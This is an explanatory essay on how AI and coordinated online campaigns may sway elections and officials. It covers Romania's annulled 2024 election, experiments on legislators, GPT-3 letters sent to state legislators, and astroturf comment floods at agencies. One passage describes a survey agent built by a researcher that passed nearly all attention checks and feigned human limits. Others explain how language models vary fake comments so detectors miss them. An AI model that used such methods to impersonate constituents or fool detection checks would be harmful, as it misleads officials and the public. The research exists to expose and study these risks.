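On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single digits, came first in the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23 percent of the vote. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election over alleged online manipulation.

The court relied heavily on intelligence documents that the president had just declassified. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks of the campaign, and a TikTok user who had paid about $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. The court held that undeclared funding and the opaque use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence" had distorted the vote and denied the candidates equal opportunities.

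Despite that wording, the published evidence on Romania contains little about generative AI. It concerns coordinated accounts, paid influencers and TikTok's recommendation system, which spread their videos. That system is a form of AI, but it did not write arguments or talk to voters. The case is therefore evidence about hidden money and platform algorithms, but only weak evidence about persuasion by chatbots or deepfakes.

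No one knows how many votes the campaign moved. Georgescu's sudden rise makes a large effect plausible, particularly because he was little known and voters had more than a dozen candidates to choose from. But many Romanians were also angry with the governing parties and might have turned to an outsider anyway. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections based solely on classified intelligence, because the public cannot check it.

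The Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that tax officials had traced one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition. The campaign ended up helping Georgescu. The party said it had ordered a different campaign and had not meant to help him. If that is true, the party's money helped a rival candidate without its knowledge.

The annulment voided the votes of more than nine million people. Officials later barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun, which Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won. The clearest consequence of the TikTok campaign was the annulment itself. The court had to judge how much the campaign had influenced voters, and the evidence could not settle that question.

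### Close races and growing exposure

People who worry about mass persuasion can accept these small estimates and reply that some elections are decided by even smaller margins. In 2020 Joe Biden carried Georgia by 11,779 votes out of about five million, so the result would have reversed if some 5,900 of his voters had switched. At the 1-point stealth effect, that would have required about a quarter of his Georgia voters to regularly use a chatbot steered against him.

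Few chatbots have that many users in one state, but a popular one might, and its company could reach them without buying advertising. The estimate is probably too high, because it applies an effect on views of basic income to a presidential race, where Velez and colleagues expect less movement and Kalla and Broockman found none from ordinary campaigning. A storm on polling day or a slightly better local campaign could also decide a race that close, so small effects do not make AI the most dangerous of the many things that could tip it.

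A stronger reply is that use is growing. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*, election-related activity made up less than 0.5 percent of the use of Anthropic's products in 2024, rising to just over 1 percent in the weeks before the US vote. The 2026 figure of more than 5 percent covers only Election Day and one product, so comparing it with the 2024 figures gives only a rough measure of growth. But the total number of conversations has also grown, and a small share of a much larger total can include many voters.

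The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that campaign strategists are publishing more material online in formats that chatbots favour, such as bullet points, in the hope of better answers about their candidates. Campaigns can try this without controlling the chatbot or giving it hidden instructions. Velez told the newspaper that chatbots probably favour candidates who are prominent in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. Velez and colleagues tested only changes to a chatbot's instructions, and say that biased sources could have larger effects than those they observed.

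People who ask for advice may also be easier to persuade than those who come across an argument. Anthropic found that most users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but that they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. One Californian told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he had turned to Claude because researching 61 candidates overwhelmed him. Voters in such contests get few cues from parties or the news, and they have started the conversation themselves. AI advice could therefore both reach and persuade a large share of them. Its effects may be closer to the large ones that survey experiments found on little-known ballot questions than to the average of zero in general elections.

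## Experiments on legislators and on the signals they rely on

A forged letter can easily reach a legislator's office, but it changes policy only if the office believes it, revises its view of what constituents want and acts on that new view. Political scientists have tested the last step using the opinions of real constituents, mostly before ChatGPT existed.

### Telling legislators what their districts think

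In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about spending proposals that the governor was putting to a special summer session. They gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. The simplest explanation is that many legislators wanted to follow opinion in their districts but didn't know what it was.

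The comparison assumes that the other half of the legislature learned nothing from the survey. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, found signs that legislators had shared the results with one another, which would narrow the gap between the two groups. Once he allowed for sharing, he estimated that the survey's total effect was about twice what Butler and Nickerson had reported.

In Butler and Nickerson's experiment, an accurate survey changed legislators' votes in one state during one session. An inaccurate survey would presumably have changed votes too if legislators had trusted it equally, but the experiment did not test that.

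### Phone calls from constituents

In 2011 Michigan was considering a bill to make public schools adopt anti-bullying policies. For *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2014) worked with a coalition campaigning for the bill. A consulting firm phoned constituents of randomly chosen legislators, described the bill and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it. The firm connected those who agreed directly to the legislator's office. Each chosen legislator was assigned 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks, and the rest received none. Legislators assigned calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

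The larger numbers of calls had no detectable extra effect. Bergan (2015) suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely on most bills that a handful of calls is enough. *Writing Your Representatives*, a forum post summarising this research, points out that the experiment was also too small to detect such differences. An earlier experiment by Bergan in New Hampshire found a larger effect, 20 points, from an average of three messages per legislator.

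If a few messages are enough, AI's ability to write a few convincing letters about each of several hundred bills matters more than its ability to write 100,000 about one. Bergan expects constituents to have less influence on well-publicised issues where the parties have already taken sides. By that reasoning, a few more letters would have done little in the Los Angeles heater vote, where the board already had 30,000 comments, but they might do much more on a bill nobody else has written about.

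The Michigan callers were real people who meant what they said, but their calls were a poor guide to opinion. The firm connected only those who agreed with the campaign, so legislators heard from dozens of supporters and from nobody who had refused. The number of calls an office received depended on the researchers' plan, not on how many people in the district cared. An interest group that pays for such calls can give a legislator the wrong impression without forging anything.

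### Four lobbying campaigns that changed nothing

An AI system could also approach legislators openly, as a lobbyist does, with facts and arguments about a bill. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested this approach with three human lobbyists in two state legislatures. In a southern state, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed randomly chosen legislators in their offices about veterans' bills. In a northern state, a college's in-house lobbyist and the president of a trade association sent legislators research on higher education funding and asked them to tweet their support.

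| Experiment | Measure of support | Not lobbied | Lobbied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern state, 2016 | Cosponsored the bill | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Northern state, 2016 | Tweeted support | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Northern state, 2017 | Tweeted support | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Northern state, 2018 | Tweeted support | 0% | 0% |

In 2016 and 2017 the northern legislators in the "not lobbied" group also got the request to tweet, but not the research. None of the differences is statistically distinguishable from zero. The southern result is precise enough to make an effect as large as Bergan and Cole's 12 points very unlikely.

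In the southern state, a nonpartisan legislative staffer gave the same briefings to other legislators, who cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills he covered. Camp and colleagues infer that legislators trust a neutral staffer more than an advocate. The evidence is weak because he happened to brief legislators on two bills that were already popular. Correcting for that reduced his estimated effect to 4 points, with a standard error of 3.1, so it may have been zero.

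Camp and colleagues approached legislators late, when the bills were largely written. They note that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when they help to draft a bill or win over a committee chair. Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as free labour also predicts this. Camp and colleagues cite an unpublished experiment by Alan Yan in which a call from an interest group's employee had no effect on state legislators' support for a bill, while calls from constituents seemed to have some effect. These studies suggest that an AI posing as a constituent would have more influence on a floor vote than an AI acting as a lobbyist.

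### How far politicians misjudge their constituents

Forged letters would do little harm if officials already had a good idea of what the public wanted. Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, collected 3,765 survey responses from American state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014. They asked respondents what percentage of people in their district would agree with various policies, and compared the answers with a very large public survey.

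| Policy | Support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Police may question anyone they think is in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |
| Abolition of all federal welfare programmes | 9% | 32% |

The politicians' estimates varied with actual opinion across districts, but were almost always too conservative. Republicans made larger errors, underestimating support for same-sex marriage by about 15 points on average, compared with 2 points for Democrats. When both candidates in a district answered, they often gave different estimates for the same voters, so at least one had to be wrong. Politicians in close races made similar errors, as did those who had commissioned more polls, although most politicians had commissioned none.

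Broockman and Skovron suspect that part of the explanation is who contacts legislators. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39 percent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the US House. The gap was 41 percent where the member was a Republican and only 9 percent where the member was a Democrat. The largest error in the table is about guns, and gun owners were nearly twice as likely as the general public to contact officials. Members of the National Rifle Association were nearly four times as likely.

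These patterns fit the explanation but don't prove it. Researchers who later interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland found the same conservative lean, and American habits of contacting officials can't explain it there.

Senior aides make similar mistakes. In August 2016 Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed 101 chiefs of staff, legislative directors and similar aides on five issues, including gun control and the minimum wage. Eighty percent said that constituents' opinions were very or extremely important to the advice they gave, yet most could describe those opinions only roughly. Aides made larger errors if they had more contact with business and conservative groups than with liberal and mass-membership groups, or if their own views were further from their constituents'.

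Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also ran two experiments within the survey. In one, they varied who had written to the office, and aides took letters from businesses to be more representative of constituents than letters from ordinary people. The other was a list experiment, a way to ask about embarrassing behaviour. Each aide said how many statements on a list were true of her, without saying which. A random half got a list with one extra statement, that she had changed her mind about legislation after a group gave her boss a campaign contribution. The difference between the two halves' average counts gives the estimated share of aides for whom the extra statement was true, which was about 45 percent.

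The survey is small, and fewer than one in ten of the aides invited took part. It measured what aides believe, and Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues do not claim to show an effect on legislation. But the results make it harder to assume that experienced staff would see through a misleading pile of mail. Many aides seem to treat what organised groups tell them as a guide to opinion in the district, even though they know who is writing.

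Officials also tend to assume that other people agree with them. Alexander Furnas explained on a Niskanen Center podcast that he and Tim LaPira found this among government officials, lobbyists and media figures. A forger may therefore do best by telling officials what they already believe. Strengthening an existing mistake is easier than creating a new one, but it may change fewer decisions.

### 32,398 emails from invented constituents

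In 2020, Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators would respond to machine-written mail as they do to mail written by people. The experiment, described in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, covered gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health and education.

Politically active students wrote a left-wing and a right-wing letter on each issue. The researchers gave these 12 letters as examples to GPT-3, OpenAI's most advanced language model at the time, and had it write 100 more for each side of each issue (Blackwood, 2023, *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*).

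Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023) explains how Kreps and Kriner made up the senders' names by combining common first names from Social Security records with common surnames from the census. They also phoned about 30 legislators' offices to learn how much email was normal, so that theirs would not look like spam. A program then emailed about 7,100 legislators every other day, with a random mix of authors and political positions. Each legislator got about five emails, and the program sent 32,398 in total.

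Legislators answered 17.3 percent of the students' emails and 15.4 percent of GPT-3's, a small but statistically significant gap. The two rates were almost identical on gun control and health. GPT-3's rate was slightly higher on education, though chance could explain that difference, and about 4 percentage points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

Some of the replies were warm. One GPT-3 email came from "Margaret", a 15-year-old whose friend had had an abortion, and the legislator thanked her by name for supporting wider access to reproductive health care. In another, "Rebecca Johnson" introduced herself as a single father. The conservative legislator who replied agreed with her about guns, asked whether Rebecca was really her name, and suggested meeting in person.

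After the experiment, Kreps and Kriner told the legislators what they had done, and some wrote back to explain how they had spotted suspicious emails. They distrusted messages that mentioned no local place. Some represented districts so small that they could tell from a name that the writer did not live there. According to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, one legislator from a less affluent district said that his constituents "write like they talk", so he had dismissed the more formal emails as spam or as coming from outside.

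These accounts came from people who already knew that some of their mail had been fake, and nobody checked how many genuine letters their rules would have rejected. A new resident with a formal style would fail at least two of the rules. Recognising names also becomes impossible in a congressional district or a large state. Even people who know that one letter is machine-written find it hard to tell the two kinds apart. The New Republic's article, by a former member of Congress, prints one sample letter of each kind, but its labels are the opposite of those in Kreps and Kriner's own account.

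The experiment also annoyed people such research depends on. Daniel Linville, who chaired the technology committee in West Virginia's House of Delegates, complained that the professors had not answered his questions about impersonating constituents. The Intermountain's *Probably needs to be a law* (2023), a newspaper column based on his account, calls the legislators victims and notes that many have little or no staff to handle mail.

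### A reply is not a changed vote

Kreps and Kriner used replies to measure whether an office found a letter credible, reasoning that a busy legislator won't answer obvious nonsense. Replies are an imperfect measure even of credibility. The legislator who wrote to "Rebecca" replied because something looked wrong, and an office may answer every letter politely without giving any of them weight.

The opposite error is also possible, because an unanswered email can still matter. More than four in five emails got no reply, whoever had written them. The former congressman who wrote The New Republic's article recalls that his briefing memos before a vote usually included a tally of constituents' emails and calls. A forged email could have entered such a tally without getting a reply.

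Kreps and Kriner also compared two kinds of forgery, since none of the 32,398 emails, including the ones students wrote, came from a constituent. The students' emails got slightly more replies. The experiment therefore showed that AI can write forged letters nearly as well as students can, at almost no cost. It could not show that offices treat forged letters like genuine ones, because Kreps and Kriner sent no genuine ones. They also did not measure whether any legislator changed a position, proposed a bill or thought differently about the district.

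The experiments show that a few contacts can change a vote on a little-known bill if legislators believe they are genuine, and that machine-written emails can get the same kind of reply as human ones. It is reasonable to infer that forged emails could change some votes, but nobody has tested the whole sequence from forged email to vote, and doing so would mean deceiving a legislature about a real law. The inference is weaker for email than for the Michigan phone calls, because a live conversation is harder to fake. The New Hampshire messages are a closer comparison to email, but that result comes from one small state.

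GPT-3 contradicted itself within a letter and sometimes confused the two sides when it argued against gun control. The models of 2026 rarely make such mistakes, and they can add a street name, imitate local speech and answer a legislator's follow-up questions. John Kaehny of the watchdog group Reinvent Albany told Gothamist that a forger could also take names from a voter database, which would defeat the check on names.

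If about 17 percent of competent letters from strangers get a reply, better writing alone would not add much. The larger change is that one person could now keep up hundreds of these correspondences, each with a consistent sender, though an invented sender such as "Rebecca" would still have trouble attending a meeting.

Legislators who discount their mail to guard against AI-written letters also discount letters from real constituents, and citizens might stop writing if they believe offices assume a machine wrote their letters. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) describes a planned survey experiment that will tell some Americans about AI-written political messages and ask whether contacting a representative still seems worthwhile.

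### Polls that software can answer

Kreps and Kriner advised legislators to rely less on the volume of mail and more on district polls and town meetings. Pollsters choose whom to ask, so an organised group can't sway a poll by writing more often. But many polls now recruit people online and pay them a small sum, and software can take part too.

*The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (*PNAS*, 2025) describes an AI agent that Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built to see whether the usual survey checks would stop it. The agent adopted a persona with a set age, education and politics, remembered its earlier answers and matched its open-ended replies to the persona's schooling. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 standard attention checks, which are questions designed to catch people or bots who aren't reading. Other questions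 are meant to expose bots by asking for something that is easy for a machine but that most people can't do, and the agent answered as if it couldn't do it either.

Westwood then calculated that between 10 and 52 false answers, at about five cents each, would have put the other candidate ahead in each of seven national polls from before the 2024 US presidential election.

The arithmetic is simple. If a poll has *n* genuine answers and one side leads by a share *L* of them, the number of false answers needed to produce a tie is

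k = L × n

In a poll of 1,500 people, a lead of 1 percentage point is 15 answers, so adding 16 false answers for the trailing side reverses it. A poll in a single legislative district might have only 150 answers, and there 12 false answers erase an 8-point lead.

A careful reader would have called the race a tie both before and after the fraud reversed the 1-point lead, because sampling error on the lead in a poll of 1,500 is about 5 points either way. Large majorities are harder to erase. Turning a 60–40 majority among 1,500 people into a tie takes 300 false answers, which would cost only $15 but would make up one in six of all the answers. It is hard to get that many invented people into one sample without the pollster noticing, and harder still when the pollster invites people at randomly chosen addresses, because an operator can't volunteer for such a poll.

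Westwood showed what an agent can do but did not show that anyone had corrupted a published election poll. The finding matters most for polls on policy questions in a single district, which are small and rare, and no election follows to show that they were wrong. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues assume that congressional offices, especially in the House, can't regularly pay for representative polls and so rely partly on polls from interest groups. If legislators act on district surveys as readily as New Mexico's did, a corrupted survey could do more harm than a pile of letters, because legislators have less reason to doubt it. Research on persuasion has the same weakness, since survey experiments also pay people to answer questions online.

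Attendance at town meetings is harder to fake with software, but attendees were never a representative sample of constituents. Broockman and Skovron quote a 2009 memo from a conservative group that aimed to "pack the hall" so that members of Congress would believe most constituents opposed President Obama's agenda.

### AI persuasion aimed at officials themselves

A chatbot might also change an official's own view of a policy without misleading her about public opinion. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this on elected officials, their staff or civil servants. Almost all the evidence on AI persuasion comes from ordinary citizens.

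One obstacle is that there are few officials and most decline to take part. Some congressional offices forbid their staff to answer surveys. If researchers split a sample the size of Hertel-Fernandez's 101 aides into two equal groups, they could reliably detect only effects above roughly 0.56 SD. Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.36 SD for an open conversation with voters, so the experiment might miss an effect on aides as large as the one on voters.

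Under Zaller's model, officials should resist persuasion better than most voters because they know more. Their resistance should be strong on abortion or guns but weak on the wording of a technical amendment, about which an aide may know little and have no opinion. The null results for human lobbyists also suggest that officials resist persuasion, but they are weak evidence about chatbots. The lobbyists in Camp and colleagues' study delivered a briefing or a one-page report, whereas the chatbots that persuaded voters answered objections for ten minutes. Aides who use chatbots to research a bill would also be asking the questions themselves, and may not think of the answers as lobbying.

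## Case reports of agencies flooded with fake or machine-written comments

Reporters and investigators have traced several real campaigns from the first emails to the final decision, but their accounts have no comparison group. No experiment has followed a forged message from an official's inbox to a changed vote.

### 20,000 emails about gas heaters

In June 2025, the board of South Coast AQMD, the Los Angeles air agency, rejected two heater rules that agency staff had spent about two years on. One covered furnaces and the other covered water heaters, and manufacturers would have paid $50 to $500 per gas heater. Takemura reports that the agency expected the rules to save about 2,500 lives, and $25 billion in health costs between 2027 and 2053.

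Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the largest campaign against the rules. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the gas utility SoCalGas. Klink hired CiviClick, a Washington company that sells software for organising letters to officials and advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". He did not answer a reporter's questions about who paid for the campaign.

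Klink and Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, explained their method in Campaigns and Elections' sponsored interview *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. CiviClick approached more than half a million people from its own database of the region and guaranteed Klink certain results. Halfway through, the agency amended the rules, and its staff pointed out that the emails were about the old version. CiviClick then ran a second round, which Klink said produced three times as many emails as the first. The total came to more than 20,000, or roughly 5,000 in the first round and 15,000 in the second.

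That is about four emails for every 100 people approached, which is not by itself a sign of forgery. But the total was unusually high for the board, which gets fewer than ten comments on most agenda items.

Some of the emails made staff suspicious. In one, the supposed writer thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several others carried different people's names but came from the same CiviClick address. The agency's cybersecurity team contacted 172 of the named senders to ask whether they had written or authorised the emails. Five answered: two said they had, and three knew nothing about the emails.

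Three of the five people who replied denied sending the emails, but almost nothing can be inferred from this about the other 167. If all 167 people who did not reply had sent theirs, 3 of the 172 emails were false, or 2 percent. If none of them had, 170 were false, or 99 percent. Even if the five who replied were a random sample of all the supposed senders, the 95 percent confidence interval for the false share would run from about 15 to 95 percent.

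The people who replied were probably not a random sample. Someone who discovers that a stranger has used her name has more reason to reply than someone who remembers clicking a button, but someone who has never heard of the campaign may take the agency's message for spam. The agency said it could not draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

No one has established that AI wrote the emails, either. The Los Angeles Times investigation that exposed the campaign, reprinted in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, described them as generated by an AI-powered platform but said it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. Clevinger has since denied using AI tools in this campaign, though he confirmed that his company offers them to clients for personalising messages. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*,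 the agency found the emails suspect after examining their wording and metadata, but did not conclude that AI had written them.

Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura that he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. Clevinger did say in the sponsored interview that his firm had sent personalised messages instead of form letters. A language model can do that cheaply, but software could vary a letter long before language models, and people can also edit a template themselves.

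In February 2026 environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, and published a search tool that lets residents check whether a comment carries their name (CleanTechnica, *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI*). State lawmakers made a similar request in March (CleanTechnica, *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, 2026). No formal investigation had begun by early March, and neither office appears to have published findings since.

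### Two votes out of twelve

Klink said that CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference", and Clevinger said, "we won by one vote." Clevinger's claim is slightly off. The board rejected the rules 7–5, with one of its 13 voting members not voting. If one opponent had switched sides, the result would have been 6–6, and a tied vote normally defeats a proposal. The rules would have passed only if two opponents had switched, or if one had switched and the thirteenth member had voted yes.

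A campaign therefore had to sway only two of the seven members to decide a policy for 17 million people. This is an argument for premise 3, that AI can steer intermediaries cheaply, but it shows only what was possible. The narrow vote doesn't show which influence mattered, because every other pressure on the members would look equally decisive.

The board also faced several other pressures. The day before the vote, Bill Essayli, the US attorney in Los Angeles, publicly threatened to sue if the board passed what he called illegal bans or penalties. Some members cited this threat as a reason for voting no, according to LAist's *Southern California air quality regulators reject plan*. The threat had some precedent, since in 2023 a federal appeals court struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. An environmental lawyer called Essayli's letter frivolous because the Los Angeles rules did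 not ban the sale of anything.

Members also gave reasons they could have reached without the emails. V. Manuel Perez, a Riverside County supervisor, said the rules would have placed a financial burden on homeowners and small businesses (Riverside County's *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025)). Patricia Lock Dawson, the mayor of Riverside, said she wanted to leave the matter to the market. Klink gave a more modest account in a statement to the Los Angeles Times, calling the emails part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments, a Democratic candidate for governor and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules.

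The split in the vote does not settle the question either. According to the list in Legal Planet, six of the seven opponents held office in Orange, Riverside or San Bernardino counties, and only one in Los Angeles County. Klink said in the interview that he had targeted Riverside and San Bernardino, where much of the region's new housing is going up. This pattern is what one would expect if the emails worked, but also if members from more conservative areas voted with the local governments around them, many of which had already opposed the rules.

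Unnamed people inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Staff whose proposal has just lost may rather blame the emails than accept that the board disliked the proposal. Klink and Clevinger, who sell campaigns like this one, also have a reason to agree. A record of each board member's position before the first emails arrived would be better evidence, but nobody appears to have published one.

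Even the genuine emails may have misled the board. In the interview, Klink described one rule as covering heaters and the other as covering air conditioners, and said homeowners would have been unable to buy gas replacements or would have paid a tax on them. If the campaign described the rules to residents in the same way, some of the 20,000 emails were sincere objections to rules the board was not considering. Asking senders whether they wrote their emails would not reveal this.

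### The Bay Area, North Carolina and Ohio

A smaller campaign around San Francisco left clearer evidence that someone had misused residents' names. In 2025 members of the Bay Area Air District's board began receiving emails, apparently from constituents, asking for studies of the economic effects of new pollution rules. The law already requires the district to do these studies. The Common Sense Coalition, an industry group backed by the Bay Area Council, had organised the emails through Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI. The council is a business association whose members include Chevron and Phillips 66.

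A watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request, and the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 were sent without the named person's consent, according to a press release from the rules' supporters that CleanTechnica reprinted as *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026). At least about 12 percent of the emails obtained were therefore false, a much firmer minimum than the 2 percent from Los Angeles. It is unknown whether AI wrote any of them. The emails went privately to board members instead of into the public record, so opponents of the campaign could not answer them until the records request succeeded.

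A similar campaign failed in North Carolina. In July 2025, the seven commissioners of Forsyth County began receiving dozens of nearly identical emails a day supporting a plan by the pipeline company Williams to lay 24 miles of new gas pipe near Winston-Salem. One commissioner, Dan Besse, counted between 1,000 and 1,500. Soraghan (2025), in *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline*, reports that one came from "sexdemon@mocospace.com" and that others arrived at three in the morning. When commissioners replied, some of the supposed senders said they had never heard of the project.

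Williams had used CiviClick to deliver the messages, and accounts of what happened conflict. A company spokesperson said local residents had sent the emails themselves from a web page and might have forgotten doing so. A Williams employee told the commissioners that outside groups had sent them on behalf of people who had opted in to support energy infrastructure in general. Clevinger said an unnamed third party had run the campaign and CiviClick was only "a conduit".

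On 28 August the commissioners, four Republicans and three Democrats, voted unanimously for a resolution raising safety and environmental concerns about the project. Besse had not expected even four votes. He told Carolina Political Review that Williams had "shot themselves in the foot" with the emails (*A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement. It backfired*, 2025). The board's Republican chairman, Don Martin, said the campaign made people wonder whether they could believe other things the company told them.

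Proving that the emails hurt Williams is no easier than proving that they helped Klink. The resolution also cited the risk of placing a fourth pipeline beside three others, environmental damage and higher electricity rates. Commissioners in neighbouring Guilford County had unanimously raised concerns in June, before the emails began, though Guilford is less conservative. The resolution was only advisory, because a federal commission decides whether Williams can build. Still, the case is a reminder that a flood of false signals can reduce an official's trust in the sender.

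In Ohio, officials noticed suspect comments and said the comments made no difference. Open Road Renewables wanted to build a 94-megawatt solar farm in Morrow County, and one of its executives reviewed the comments that opponents had filed with the state's Power Siting Board. He found at least 34 whose writers had apparently given false names or falsely said they lived in the county (Kowalski 2026, *Are Faked Public Comments About To Tank An Ohio Solar Farm?*). Reporters tried to verify the names and could confirm only one, whose email address did not work (Ohio Citizen Action, *Fake Comments Are Threatening a $98 Million Ohio Solar Project*).

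The board refused the permit in March 2026. It acknowledged the doubts about the comments but said there was substantial opposition without them. Kowalski explains in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* that the board has tended to reject solar farms when every nearby local government opposes them. In December its staff had recommended approval because one township, Cardington, was neutral. Then a Cardington trustee changed his mind, saying the staff report did not sit well with him. The trustees voted 2–1 against the project, the staff changed their recommendation to rejection, and the board agreed.

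Nothing published links the trustee's change of mind to the suspect comments. But the case shows that influence would have been easiest in the township. The state board that received the comments could rely on other evidence of local opinion, and that evidence depended on a single township vote.

The developer had an interest in finding fakes. It also reported that, after it removed duplicate, anonymous and unverifiable comments, nearly half of those from nearby towns supported the project. Fake comments had appeared in Ohio before, on the other side of the energy debate. In 2023 a reporter found that comments supporting fracking in state parks had been submitted under the names of dozens of Ohioans who had not sent them, according to *Ohio Oil and Gas Land Management Commission must remove deceptive letters* (Becker, Grim and colleagues, 2024). In August 2026, *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments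 On Clean Energy* (Kowalski, 2026) reported that the state's regulators had done little about the problem.

### Fake comments before ChatGPT

In the largest known case, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received about 22 million comments on its 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all online traffic alike. The New York attorney general, Letitia James, reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. The case involved no generative AI.

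The broadband industry had spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per comment, on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, all in favour of repeal. A 19-year-old college student submitted another 7.7 million in favour of net neutrality, using automated software and invented names. Some of the names belonged to people who had died, according to Techdirt's *Fake Comments Are Plaguing Government Agencies And Nobody Much Seems To Care* (2018).

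The industry had hired firms that collect people's contact details for marketers, expecting them to recruit real supporters, but several fabricated people's consent instead. The attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fabrication. In 2023 three of the firms agreed to pay $615,000 in penalties, which Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) describes as trivial.

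This helps explain how fake comments can appear without anyone at the top ordering them. A contractor who has promised a set number of messages has a reason to invent some if too few people agree to take part. Likewise, Clevinger's firm guaranteed results to Klink, and at least one contractor stood between Williams and the people whose names appeared on the emails. Nobody has shown that CiviClick fabricated anything, but the arrangement made it hard for a client to know whether it had.

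The FCC repealed the rules that December by 3 votes to 2, along party lines. Its chairman, Ajit Pai, had opposed them since the agency adopted them in 2015, so the fake comments probably did not change the outcome, even though they outnumbered the genuine ones by more than four to one. Techdirt suggests that fake comments instead give cover to regulators who want to make an unpopular decision anyway. If so, they may be most useful to officials who are not deceived by them.

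Two years later Max Weiss, then an undergraduate at Harvard, tested whether comments written by a language model could pass as human. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019) describes how he trained GPT-2, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, to write comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He used a program to submit 1,001 of them to a federal website and stopped when they made up more than half of the 1,810 comments on the plan. He then told the agency what he had done and withdrew them. People he asked to sort a sample of the comments into human and machine-written did no better than chance.

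Weiss's test shows that the website had no working defence against even a weak model in 2019. Because he withdrew the comments, the test could not show whether they would have affected the decision on Idaho's plan. This is the only case described here in which a language model is known to have written the comments.

Language models mainly help forgers by removing the repeated wording and structure that give fake comments away. The data scientist Jeff Kao found about 1.3 million comments in the net neutrality docket that somebody had made by swapping synonyms into a single template. He could group them because their sentences followed the same order, a pattern that would have been mostly missing if a language model had varied each comment. Forsyth County's commissioners also noticed that their emails were nearly identical. CiviClick advertises an AI message generator that it says makes legislative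 staff 86 percent less likely to flag a message as a form email.

But the 2017 campaign was expensive because the industry was paying for people's names and their agreement, and AI supplies neither. Most of the other clues would also remain if the comments were better written. A forger who uses a real resident's name and email address still risks an official writing back to that resident, which is how the North Carolina campaign was exposed. A forger who invents a resident avoids that risk, but the name will not match a voter list.

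### What the law says about numbers

Legally, the number of comments on a federal rule should hardly matter. Under notice and comment, an agency must consider the relevant arguments that people submit and answer the significant ones, and a thousand copies of the same letter contain only one argument. Marcum and Paine (2026), who have both handled public comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments arrive. If agencies followed the law strictly, a flood of fake comments that added no new argument would only create clerical work.

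The number of comments can still matter, partly because many decisions fall outside this law. The South Coast board and the Forsyth commission consist largely or wholly of elected politicians, who want to know how many voters are angry. Ohio's siting board goes further, because it must decide whether a solar farm serves the public interest and it weighs local opposition in that decision. Critics told Kowalski that this turns the permit into a local popularity contest.

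The influence is less direct at federal agencies. Staff have to sort through whatever arrives, which takes time from other work. A company can exploit this by sending long technical filings, which Wagner calls information capture. A high comment count also attracts news coverage, which members of Congress and the officials' superiors read. Marcum and Paine found that federal agencies published about 46,000 comments a year on proposed rules from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Most of this growth comes from a few rules that attract very large organised campaigns, which are becoming more frequent.

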